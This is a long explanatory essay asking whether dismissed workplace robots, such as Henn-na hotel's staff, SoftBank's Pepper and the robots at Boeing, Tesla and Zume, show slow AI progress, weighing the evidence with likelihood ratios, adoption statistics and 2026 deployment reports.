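# Do robots' failures at work show how fast AI is progressing?

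## The inference from robot failures to slow AI progress

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves a physical part, such as a wheel, an arm or a pair of legs. Factories have used robots for decades. More recently, companies have begun to control them with artificial intelligence (AI) and offer them for work in warehouses, shops and homes, often as humanoids, which are roughly human-shaped. Many of these machines do badly. Employers have tried robots and then removed them, as a Japanese hotel did with much of its robot staff, and robots still fail at chores a child can do. Over the same years, AI that works only on computers has become able to pass exams and write software. Some people think robots are the better measure of AI progress and conclude that AI as a whole is advancing slowly. Others think the robots' failures are mostly irrelevant to that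 question.

### Robots and the software behind them

A scripted robot, such as a welding arm on a car line, repeats movements that an engineer programmed in advance, and it works only if every part arrives in the expected place. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, so the person does the seeing and deciding and the robot carries out the movements. An autonomous robot acts without a person controlling its movements. According to Hindustan Times' 2026 article *Humanoid robots are coming*, the best robots until recently needed remote control or laborious hand-programming, but now an operator can give them a goal and let them work on their own.

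Spectators often can't tell whether a robot is acting on its own or being controlled remotely. In October 2024, several of Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a launch event, and Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says it is pretty clear that people were steering them remotely. If so, the hardware was good enough to tend a bar but the software wasn't. Other machines combine the two kinds of control. Hindustan Times reports that some firms pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles that partly drive themselves.

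The AI also comes in different kinds. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, learn mainly from text and images and produce mainly text and code. Companies train robot models specifically to control robots. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. The internet supplies text in bulk, but nobody has a comparable store of recorded robot movements, so researchers have to make their own. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, the company Physical Intelligence had people control the robot's movements during the task, then trained a model on 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI.

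Robot models are also small. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for manipulation (grasping, moving and changing objects) train on roughly 1% of the computing power that frontier models in other fields use. A shortage of data appears to be holding them back. So when a robot's failure at a job is reported as a failure of AI, the robot may contain almost no AI or only a small robot model, and it probably doesn't contain a frontier model.

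### The argument and the people who make it

If a machine did physical work reliably for less money than workers, employers would adopt it and keep using it to save on wages. Robots have been available for years, with a great deal of money and effort behind them, but few remain in use. So they cannot do the work. Better AI should have made them able to do it, and therefore AI cannot be advancing very fast.

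The argument is stronger than it is sometimes given credit for, because success at a job is hard to fake. A demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* points out, in a room arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. An employer also sees the ninety-nine failures. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist Robin Hanson wanted researchers to track the automation of American jobs over time as a possible proxy for AI progress. His proposal also assumes that the work employers automate is some evidence of what machines can do.

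Several writers have argued, or come close to arguing, that robots' failures show AI is progressing slowly. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, observes that fine motor control lags far behind language models. It quotes the forecasters Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who counted walking machines, driverless cars and AI radiologists as failures "despite massive effort" and called this a bearish signal. Driverless cars are now a weaker example, since Waymo runs robotaxis in 11 cities. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less everything a person can. Its reasons for doubt include "dismal" progress on robotics and AI's failure to take over even the jobs that seem to suit it best.

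The most prominent person making a version of this argument in 2026 is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. At the RAISE Summit in Paris, he pointed out that there are still no domestic robots and no Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he offered these gaps as proof that language models will not lead to real intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video or industrial sensor readings. He has a stake in the claim, having raised a reported $1 billion for a company that pursues a different method. Because he is criticizing a particular method, a person could agree with him about language models and still expect AI to move quickly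 by another route.

### An exchange about whether robots matter

In February 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture published *AGI in sight*, which gave AGI a significant probability of arriving within five years and listed robots among the obstacles the field had recently overcome. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter who broadly agreed with the post objected to that item. They wrote that robotics was not moving nearly as fast as the rest of machine learning, and that in any case a good deal of bad reasoning about AGI came from scepticism about robots, which the commenter called "mostly irrelevant in my model".

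Someone else asked why the scepticism would be unjustified. Robots need to be reliable, because an unreliable robot destroys itself and whatever is near it. Language models are unreliable too, but people supervise them. So the trouble with robots might point to something fundamental that the whole field has yet to learn.

The writer of the answer conceded that highly capable robots running on machine learning would be evidence that AGI was near, so their absence must be evidence that it is not. But the writer still considered robots partly a red herring, because the dangers that worried them came from reasoning and planning, which don't require hands. The writer also thought many people were going by a feeling that a clumsy robot isn't frightening, rather than weighing evidence. A co-author of the post then agreed that robotics had been slower and added better examples.

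Another participant defended robots on different grounds, arguing that they look backward partly because people judge them more strictly. For illustration, the participant said people expect a machine that moves heavy metal to work at least 99.99% of the time but forgive a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Elsewhere in the thread, people still used physical tasks as yardsticks for AGI, such as loading a dishwasher, making an omelette, or driving a car.

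### What a failure might be evidence about

In late 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Agibot put six humanoid robots to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours and streamed the shift. They completed 1,730 tasks, from greeting customers to making coffee. Four of the robots did adequately. The cleaning robot went off course after encountering a full trash can, left the shop and never found its way back, and the robot on shelf duty couldn't keep up. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store* concluded that humanoids are not necessarily equipped to do even routine jobs without human help.

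That is a conclusion about level, meaning how good robots are now, and it is fairly safe here because the report describes what went wrong. A report that only says an employer got rid of a robot supports it less well, because it leaves open whether the robot could do the work when tested. Robots that work well are not always widely adopted. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, talking with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*), recalled visiting a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They seemed to work great, and he wrote that they were about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, but he suspected thin margins, repairs and the human labour the robots still needed.

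The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks this sort of delay is normal. Deployment, the regular use of a machine in real work, is slower than research. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by Brooks, estimates that even ordinary software takes 20 years or more to spread. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway in 1987, and in 2026 San Francisco's driverless fleet is still tiny compared with the city's ordinary traffic. *‘tech economics’ directory*, a web page on automation and productivity, adds that firms have built their processes around human workers and must rethink them before a machine fits in. This all helps explain why few employers have robots, but it is less useful for explaining why an employer who already has one would get rid of it. Getting rid of a robot is therefore better evidence that it can't do the work than never having had one.

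Even when a robot plainly can't do the work, the problem may be its body rather than its software. Cotra and Lee disagree about which is the bigger bottleneck for humanoids. Cotra leans towards "brains", while Lee stresses the human hand, with its many touch sensors, and the durability of a body that can work for decades. Some failures have nothing to do with AI. Agility Robotics' chief technology officer told Understanding AI that a few of the company's robots began to fall over when they crouched, after thousands of steps in the field, because a flexing circuit board had worked a cable loose.

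Measuring how quickly robots are improving takes at least two observations at different times, and a single failure is only one. Matt Beane, who studied robots in workplaces at MIT, made this point in Robohub's *Robots and the economy* (2013), where he proposed judging robots by performance per unit of time. He compared how far machines could navigate autonomously in six hours. One laboratory robot managed 20 metres in 1979, and a different one managed 2,000 metres in 1992. By 2010 Google's car could have covered about 627 kilometres. The comparison is rough, as Beane admitted. It mixes indoor floors, desert and motorway, and he calculated the last figure from an assumed speed. Still, nobody would have used either the 1979 or the 1992 robot for transport work, even though the later one could travel a hundred times as far.

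This kind of improvement is hard to see in employers' decisions, because an employer keeps robots only once they are reliable enough. Suppose the robots in a shop attempt 1,730 tasks a day. If they succeed 99% of the time, the staff deal with about 17 failures daily, and the manager sends the robots back. At 99.9% there are still nearly two failures a day, and perhaps the manager sends them back again, although the error rate has fallen by nine-tenths. Someone who saw only these two decisions would see no progress. At 99.99% a failure comes about once in six days. It is fair to object that the last stretch can be very long. Lee notes that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago and that nobody could predict how long 99.99% would take.

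The remaining step is to infer how fast AI in general is improving from how fast robots are improving. This assumes that improvements in frontier models soon carry over to robots. If that carry-over is strong and quick, stagnant robots would be a bad sign for AI as a whole, but if it is weak or slow, frontier models could improve rapidly while robots don't. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives one reason for caution. Developers can test an improved AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but they have to test an improved robot in the real world. Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find hard what people find easy, suggests another reason. Coefficient Giving lists as an open question whether progress in AI could bring sudden progress in robots.

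Robots could also matter a great deal to how much AI speeds up the economy, which is a different question from how fast AI is progressing. The Gradient argues that housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all depend on physical work, so AI that can't do such work would speed up the economy much less than its abilities on computer tasks suggest. That may well be right, and it would hold even if frontier models were improving very quickly.

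### How much one dismissal should count

Even if a failed robot is some evidence, as the writer on LessWrong granted, the question remains how strong that evidence is. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. If the ratio is 1, the observation should not change anyone's beliefs, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more they should change.

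Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person starts out thinking AI in general is equally likely to be advancing fast or slowly. An employer then tries a robot and dismisses it, which has a probability of 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.9 if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. Now imagine 100 worlds, 50 with fast progress and 50 with slow. The dismissal happens in 40 of the fast ones and 45 of the slow ones. Progress is fast in 40 of those 85 worlds, so the person's probability of fast progress drops from 50% to about 47%.

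Other invented numbers give a very different result:

| Chance of dismissal if progress is fast | Chance of dismissal if progress is slow | Likelihood ratio | Belief in fast progress falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 47% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 10% |

The robot and the employer are the same in every row. The rows differ in how likely the dismissal would be if AI were progressing fast, and most of the disagreement about robots is about that probability. Brooks's slow clocks raise it, as do weak carry-over, fragile bodies and high repair bills, because each gives employers a reason to do without robots however good frontier models become. A case that ruled out those explanations would lower it. Suppose a person had already done the whole job well by teleoperating the same robot at an acceptable cost. The body would then be adequate. If advances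 in frontier models also carried over quickly to robots, and the robot still failed as soon as the operator let go of the controls, the dismissal would be strong evidence against fast progress.

If a dismissal has probability 0.8 under fast progress and 0.9 under slow progress, as in the first row, then an employer keeps the robot with probability 0.2 or 0.1. Keeping it is twice as likely under fast progress, and would raise the belief in fast progress from 50% to 67%. A robot that keeps its job would then be much stronger evidence than one that loses it, because keeping the job is the rarer event.

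Ten independent dismissals, each with the likelihood ratio of 0.89, would lower the belief from 50% to about 24%, but dismissals often aren't independent. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for only five to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down, according to an analyst quoted by Understanding AI. If ten employers gave up on the G1 for that reason, the later reports would add almost nothing to the first, because they would all describe the same fault.

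## Reports of robots that lost their jobs

The usual reason given for dismissing a robot is that it was bad at its job. Five cases have been reported in enough detail to check this: a hotel, a humanoid, an aircraft factory, a car factory and a pizza company. The robots often were bad at their jobs, but their failures varied a good deal, and some had little to do with AI.

### The Henn-na hotel

The Henn-na hotel opened in 2015 with about 80 robots, beside a theme park in Sasebo, a rural part of western Japan with a severe shortage of workers. The hotel wanted robots to save labour and attract tourists. Guests liked the first ones, so it bought many more for entertainment, including a team of dancers for the lobby. The general manager, Takeyoshi Oe, said the problems piled up at that point. A guest who visited in mid-2016 recalled that about half of the puppy-sized dancers seemed to be broken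 or out of charge. *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* (The Wall Street Journal, 2019), the original report behind many later accounts, said that the number of robots had grown to 243 and that the managers had removed more than half of them by January 2019.

Meanwhile the company had cut its human staff from thirty when the hotel opened to seven per hotel by the time it had a second one, PTS News reported. With 243 robots, that is about 35 robots per employee. Alastair Gale, the Journal's correspondent, said in WFAE's *This Time Humans Triumph Over Robots As They Take Back Hotel Jobs* (2019) that the seven spent most of their time recharging robots or helping guests when the robots failed. So upkeep was a large part of the trouble, and it would have been smaller if the hotel had stopped at 80 robots.

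Some of the robots had physical limits. The two luggage carriers could reach only about two dozen of the hotel's more than 100 rooms, because they could travel only on flat surfaces and might malfunction in the rain. The velociraptor robots at the check-in desk couldn't copy a foreign guest's passport, so a person had to come out from behind a curtain to do it.

Others failed at conversation. Instead of a telephone, each room had a doll-shaped assistant, Churi, which could make small talk and adjust the heating and lights but gave no useful answer when guests asked when the theme park opened. It also mistook one man's snoring for a request and woke him every few hours to ask him to repeat it. The main concierge robot couldn't answer questions about flight schedules or the sights of nearby cities.

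By then guests were comparing these machines with Siri and Alexa. Churi had been in service for four years, which Oe thought "really old", given how often people replace their phones. He had considered upgrading some of the robots but worried about the cost of doing it repeatedly. Churi may not have got any worse, but phone assistants had improved, so an assistant that might have been acceptable in 2015 had become an embarrassment. Such a removal is more likely if the technology is moving quickly, so its likelihood ratio could even favour fast progress. This support is limited, though, because a device that wakes people because they snore would annoy them in any year.

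Today's chatbots easily answer the questions that Churi and the concierge could not. Someone who concluded from the story in 2019 that machines were decades away from answering a hotel guest's questions would have been proved wrong within about four years.

People took over much of the work at first, a company official confirmed in the South China Morning Post's *AI fail*, adding that the chain was planning a new generation of robots. The Sasebo hotel kept a large mechanical arm that stores and retrieves luggage, and newer branches kept the robots that had proved useful. Tokyo Updates' *Travel Tech Tokyo* reports that one Tokyo branch has since gone back to an unstaffed reception, where holograms of dinosaurs and ninjas greet guests. A spokeswoman quoted in Briefly's *Want a Different Kind of Work Trip?* said the chain now decides on robots case by case and is considering more as they become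 dependable.

### Pepper

Pepper is a child-sized humanoid on wheels that the Japanese technology investor SoftBank introduced in 2014. It could chat a little, and SoftBank promoted it as a robot with emotions. Businesses could rent one from $550 a month. Several later stopped using it, and The Wall Street Journal's *Humanoid Robot Keeps Getting Fired From His Jobs* (2021) describes what happened at each.

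Nissei Eco, a plastics manufacturer that also had a funeral business, programmed Pepper to chant Buddhist scriptures. The robot kept breaking down in rehearsal, and the company sent it back rather than risk a breakdown at a funeral. Ittokai, a nursing-home operator, took three Peppers in 2016 to lead singing and exercises, at around $900 a month each. The residents lost interest, the robots could lead only a few exercises, and mechanical errors sometimes stopped them mid-shift. Ittokai ended the arrangement after three years, which would have cost about $97,000 at that rate. Mizuho, a bank, put Pepper in its lobby in 2015 to recommend financial products. Pepper was gone by 2021, and the bank declined to explain why.

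Most of these robots lost their jobs because they couldn't do the work or broke down. Three people who knew the business told Reuters that Pepper's limited functions and unreliability had hurt sales, and that the French engineers had clashed with the Tokyo management (Nussey, *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*). Hyuga and Alpeyev (2021) reported in *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions* that even the "emotion engine", Pepper's main selling point, made the robot switch between states too quickly and unnaturally.

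Customers' expectations made things worse. The roboticist Takayuki Furuta told the Journal that people expect human intelligence from something with a human shape. In *Konnichiwa, Mr. Robot*, Leung (2024) observed hotel visitors around robot staff and found that the more realistic a robot's face was, the more people expected it to act like a person. The sample was small and all the visitors were Asian, so the study offers only modest support for Furuta's view. If he is right, the same machine shaped like a stuffed animal would have drawn fewer complaints, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to what the machine could do.

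SoftBank stopped producing Pepper in August 2020, after making about 27,000 units. The company said unsold stock had piled up, and a spokeswoman told AFP that a rental business doesn't need many new robots (via ABS-CBN News). Stock would also pile up if customers didn't want the robot. The halt is better evidence against Pepper than any one customer's story, because it reflects demand from all customers.

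Industry watchers told the Journal that smart speakers and phone assistants now do many of Pepper's jobs more reliably and for less money. SoftBank moved on to Whiz, a floor-cleaning robot it had introduced in 2018. When Pepper was new, people had often asked whether it could vacuum. Some Peppers kept working, teaching children and entertaining diners in a Tokyo café. During the pandemic, a few were used in hotels for Covid-19 patients, where the staff wanted to keep their distance.

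### Boeing and Tesla

In 2015, Boeing introduced robots to join the fuselage panels of its 777 airliner, a job in which mechanics had inserted some 60,000 rivets per plane with hand-held tools. The robots worked together on the inside and outside of upright panels, drilling holes and fastening the panels together, but Boeing struggled to coordinate the two sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019) describes a surge in overtime and in jobs that workers had to finish after the jets had left the factory. One mechanic called the system "a horrible failure" in a 2016 Seattle Times interview, quoted by Mind Matters' *Boeing Workers, Please Don’t Kick the Robot on Its Way Out*. The system didn't work often enough for an aircraft line, although when it did work, according to Leeham News (2019), it cut the time dramatically and reduced injuries.

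In mid-2019 Boeing began to replace the robots on the forward and aft sections of the 777. Much of the job stayed automated, although headlines treated the change as a victory for people. Boeing's *777 Quality Information*, a page that defends the aircraft's quality and so has reason to present the change favorably, describes the new method. Mechanics attach flexible tracks to the fuselage, and computer-controlled drills move along them to make the holes, one of the most physically demanding parts of the job. The mechanics then fit the fasteners by hand, a task the robots had previously done. Boeing planned no change in total staffing. It still uses robots on the middle section of the 777 and on the wings of the newer 777X. It also redesigned parts of the build around easier fasteners, and a Boeing vice president said the episode had "taught us how to design for automation".

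Tesla had a similar problem with the Model 3, its first mass-market car. The company had promised to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 and missed the target badly. Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* that the chief executive admitted in April 2018 that too many robots had contributed to what he called "production hell". Tesla tore out a complex network of conveyor belts, according to BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*, and put up a tent outside the factory so that people could do more of the work by hand, according to Claims Journal (2019). It did not give up on automation, though. Also in April 2018, it stopped the line for four to five days to "improve automation", as MIT Technology Review noted.

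The main fault was probably in Tesla's plan. A month before Musk's admission, the analyst Max Warburton had co-written a report that called Tesla's hope of automating most of the work a "fallacy". He said that many manufacturers had already tried to automate final assembly and that it doesn't work. Warburton could expect the failure from the history of car factories alone, so it should not change anyone's view of AI by much. Boeing's case is similar. Its robots had trouble with synchronised, precise movement, and neither Boeing nor the newspaper mentions any machine learning in them.

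### Zume's pizzas

Zume, a Californian company founded in 2015, used robots to press dough, spread sauce and lift pizzas in and out of an oven. It raised $445 million, including $375 million from SoftBank. Zume planned to finish cooking the pizzas in ovens on its delivery trucks so that they would arrive fresh. The cheese slid off on San Francisco's hills (Fortune, 2023). In January 2020 Zume closed the pizza business and cut 330 jobs, 53% of its staff (Restaurant Business, *Zume shuts down its robot-powered pizza business*).

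The software architect Brendan Dixon wrote about the company's troubles in Mind Matters' *Pizza Robots Get the Pink Slip*, suggesting that if a robot can't make a pizza, perhaps we expect too much of robots and value human work too little. But Zume's robots did make pizzas. Reviewers disagreed about the quality (one compared the crust to cardboard, another praised the toppings), and any flaws could come from the recipe as easily as from the robots. Baking on a moving truck would be just as hard for a human cook. Zume's chief executive told employees that the company would still automate food production for other firms, according to the Mountain View Voice (2020). Robotics 24/7's *7 Pizza Making Robot Startups Trying to Get a Slice* lists seven companies that were still building pizza robots and two, including Zume, that had dropped out.

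### Sorting the causes

| Robot | Could it do the task? | What else counted against it | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henn-na room assistant and concierge | Only simple requests | Age, cost of upgrades, comparison with phones | Staff in the lobby |
| Henn-na luggage carriers | For under a quarter of the rooms | Slow and noisy | Staff |
| Pepper at the nursing home | In part | Breakdowns, rent, fading novelty | Unknown |
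| Boeing's fuselage robots | Not reliably | Overtime and rework | Automated drills, with mechanics fitting fasteners |
| Tesla's assembly automation | Not well enough to meet targets | A plan to automate too much | More manual work |
| Zume's pizza robots | Yes, to mixed reviews | Ovens in moving trucks | Nothing at Zume |

In every row but the last, the robot did not do the work well enough. People who read these stories as evidence of the robots' limitations are mostly right, and bad management does not explain all of the failures.

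It is harder to infer the pace of AI from these failures. The hotel's talking robots, and to a large extent Pepper, failed at conversation, where AI has since improved enormously. Boeing's and Tesla's troubles were with factory machinery. Only the two luggage carriers were autonomous robots that failed at moving around an ordinary building. All of these machines also predate vision-language-action models for robots, so they can't show whether such models are improving quickly, although a present-day robot that failed at the same jobs might.

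### Which dismissals become news

A robot that loses its job to a person makes a good story because people expect the reverse. Zume closed its pizza business in the same week that three San Francisco coffee shops with robot baristas shut, and Inquirer's *Robots out of work as automated businesses close in Bay Area* (2020) called it a bad week for robots. A robot barista making coffee as usual isn't news. Both of the Journal's reports are now in the AI Incident Database, an archive of things that have gone wrong with AI. Collecting such cases is sensible, but they would be a poor basis for estimating a success rate.

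Retelling can also exaggerate a failure. Digital Trends' *A Japanese hotel fires half its robot staff*, a summary of the Journal's report, listed the two velociraptors among the dismissed robots. But the Journal reported that they were still at the check-in desk, with human help, and WFAE also reported that they had kept their jobs. A company official told the South China Morning Post that the chain had withdrawn dinosaur and humanoid receptionists at its properties, so what happened may vary by branch.

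The Journal doesn't report how many customers gave up on Pepper. It names four, which together account for perhaps half a dozen of the 27,000 robots. The rest may have been just as disappointing, and some certainly ended up on flea-market sites for a few hundred dollars. But readers can't tell from the article whether the four customers were typical or just had the best anecdotes.

People also tend to stop calling a machine a robot once it works. The drills that replaced Boeing's robots are automatic machines, yet the Los Angeles Times began its story with "Score one for the humans". Few people would call a hologram at an unstaffed hotel desk a robot, although it stands where a robot receptionist used to. If successful machines get other names, a list of things still called robots will overrepresent failures.

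### How many robots stayed

Nobody seems to have counted how many robots keep their jobs for each one that loses its job. The nearest substitute is a yearly count by an industry body, the International Federation of Robotics, published in September 2026 as *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. They installed more than 600,000 robots that year, and the federation expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

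A rise of 9% to 5 million is a gain of roughly 410,000 robots. If factories installed about 600,000 that year, about 190,000 dropped out of the total. It is unclear from these figures how many had worn out and how many had disappointed their owners. The Henn-na hotel removed about 120 robots, far fewer than the normal turnover of machines, which hardly anyone reports.

Steady buying on this scale is fair evidence that many robots are worth their cost, since factories that regretted buying them would presumably stop ordering more. It is weaker evidence that the technology is improving. China took 59% of the new robots in 2025, while installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. These differences probably depend more on where companies are building factories than on what robots can do.

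The International Federation of Robotics counts service robots separately, and these are closer to Pepper and the hotel's machines. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that suppliers sold almost 250,000 for professional use in 2025, up 24%. Of these, 47% were for transport and logistics. Hospitality came second, mostly with robots for guiding people, giving information or telepresence, so companies are still buying machines for much the same work that Pepper lost. But sales of hospitality robots had fallen by 11% in 2024, to a little over 42,000, according to the federation's *Weltweiter Boom bei Service-Robotern*. All the service-robot figures come from a sample of suppliers that changes from year to year, so the growth rates are rough. Sales also don't show whether customers kept the robots, and by that measure Ittokai's three Peppers would have looked like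 a good sign in 2016.

The 5 million factory robots are only a partial answer to the argument from dismissals, because most of them probably contain little AI. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) follows an international standard in defining an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement. A machine can meet that definition without sensing or learning anything. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that about 59% of new industrial robots handle parts and tend other machines, and 16% weld and solder. Robot arms that follow fixed scripts have long done this kind of work. In a survey of trends for 2026, the federation described robots that use AI to work independently as "becoming more common", which suggests that they are still a minority.

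The count disproves the claim that robots can't hold down jobs, but someone who argues from robots to AI can reasonably reply that scripted robots are the wrong ones to count. The machines that failed at Boeing and Tesla were of the same general kind, so anyone who leaves out the millions of scripted robots that work should leave out those failures too. A fairer comparison would use robots that have to perceive and decide for themselves, and there are far fewer of those. The federation puts sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in 2025, mostly for specialised uses and often with a person at the controls.

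## Robots at work in 2026

Some robots that perceive and decide for themselves are used at work. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed the best robot of any shape for each of 14 tasks. They excluded scripted and teleoperated machines.

They sorted the tasks into five stages. At the early research stage, robots have shown only fragments of a task. "Significant limits in lab" means robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means most of the required abilities work fairly reliably in controlled settings, so a company could consider using the robots. A pilot deployment is real work in a few places or under restricted conditions, and a production deployment is commercial use with proven economic value.

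| Stage | Tasks at that stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Delivering food; taking a person through a large building |
| Validated in lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
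| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks have reached real use, but only one of the 11 that involve manipulation has. Navigation tolerates larger errors, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also doesn't require managing contact forces, and what a robot learns about it in simulation carries over better to the real world. Caterpillar and Komatsu already have thousands of self-driving trucks working in remote mines.

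Robots do better at warehouse picking than at other manipulation tasks because a company can design the warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks items as different as books and bags of sweets, works at close to human speed in an area without people and signals for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to move it into position first.

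Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. Rivière and Denain found no official figures for underwater vehicles, so they inferred from several organisations' years of use that the vehicles are well over 99% reliable. This is the reverse of the argument from dismissals, and it's reasonable here because a customer who pays for pictures of a pipeline will notice if they don't arrive.

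### Narrow versions of hard tasks

The number of tasks in the upper rows depends on how broadly the reviewers defined each one. The battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which are notoriously hard for robots to handle. But Rivière and Denain defined their cable task as wiring up the inside of a desktop computer, which no robot has attempted.

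Laundry is similar. In three months, robots from Dyna Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, and 99% of the towels passed inspection. Laundry folding in general stays in the laboratory row because households also have jeans, sheets and jumpers. Dyna has also reported that a robot folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at 60% of human speed. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, so either the folds were complicated or the 60% figure is too high.

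Pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities use Galbot robots, which have a head and arms on a wheeled base, to pick medicines off the shelf for online orders. Daily Observer's *Humanoid robots aren't ready to take jobs yet* (2026), a Reuters examination based on 40 interviews and nearly 1,000 government purchases, gives the company's figures of about a minute per item and a success rate above 95%. Most failures happen because the robot can't grip an item, so customers seldom get the wrong medicine, which would be much worse. Galbot has not timed its robots against pharmacists.

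Understanding AI reported that a Galbot robot in a pharmaceutical warehouse took around 40 seconds per item, and that the company had to train it for five minutes on each new product. According to the article, most humanoid robots do jobs like this, where the work varies too much for ordinary automation but not too much for current AI.

### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Package sorting may soon move up a row. Figure, an American company, had earlier shown a humanoid doing it for an hour at about a quarter of a worker's speed. In May 2026 it streamed a longer run, described in heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. Three robots took turns at a conveyor belt, turning each package so that its barcode faced down. Figure had planned an eight-hour shift, but the robots ran for 200 hours and sorted 249,560 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds. In a separate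 ten-hour contest, an intern sorted 12,924 packages and the robot 12,732.

Figure's chief executive said there had been no failures. He evidently meant breakdowns, because the robots dropped some packages and misplaced others. The run was also a test rather than a real job. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* explains that the belt ran in a loop inside Figure's own building and returned the same parcels to the chute. The run is good evidence of how fast and how long the robots can work, but weaker evidence of their accuracy, because heise online gives no count of the errors, which an employer would want to know first.

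Figure's robots have also worked for a customer. *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), a December survey in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that one spent 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, loading parts into welding fixtures for more than 30,000 cars. A newer model arrived in June 2026 to take jumbled components out of large containers and arrange them on carts in the right order. BMW presumably got some use from the first robot, since it took a second for a less orderly task. But Vedomosti describes most humanoids in factories as test projects, including one on trial at BMW's Leipzig plant since late 2025.

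Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has a longer record with one employer. The logistics company GXO began trials in 2023 and signed a commercial contract in 2024. According to ekriti.gr's *Αυτό το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ έχει ήδη μετακινήσει 100.000 κιβώτια*, Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, and in October 2026 GXO announced that it would use Digit in two more warehouses from early 2027. GXO's decision to expand after two years of watching Digit work is good evidence that the robot is worth its price. The volume is still modest, since Figure's robots handled more than twice as many packages in eight days of testing.

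Robots can spend a long time in service without doing much work. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Kuavo humanoids that load parts at a Chinese bearing factory. After a year they had handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%, in around 1,000 hours of running time. That is about one part a minute, so the 1,000 hours are presumably the total for all the robots, or about 80 hours each. A skilled worker loads a part in about 15 seconds and could have loaded all 60,000 in 250 hours, or roughly six weeks of full-time work.

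Other robots do better at a single station. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot called the G2 that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. In a trial at an electronics manufacturer, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, though a robot that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks would have about a one-in-ten chance of doing the same. Another company, Aitu, is testing robots in garment factories and says they separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, for one product and one type of cloth. It estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. These are the makers' own figures, and Aitu's general manager says the robots still can't run a whole production flow without people.

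Companies sometimes choose other robots over humanoids. The carmaker Geely tested humanoids from UBTech, one of China's largest makers, on sorting and carrying, but told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles handle all the key tasks on its working assembly line. A fixed arm can finish a loading cycle in as little as 10 seconds, while the humanoid Kuavo needs 35 to 40. Geely's choice counts against humanoids, but it hardly seems a setback for automation.

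### Robots that governments pay for

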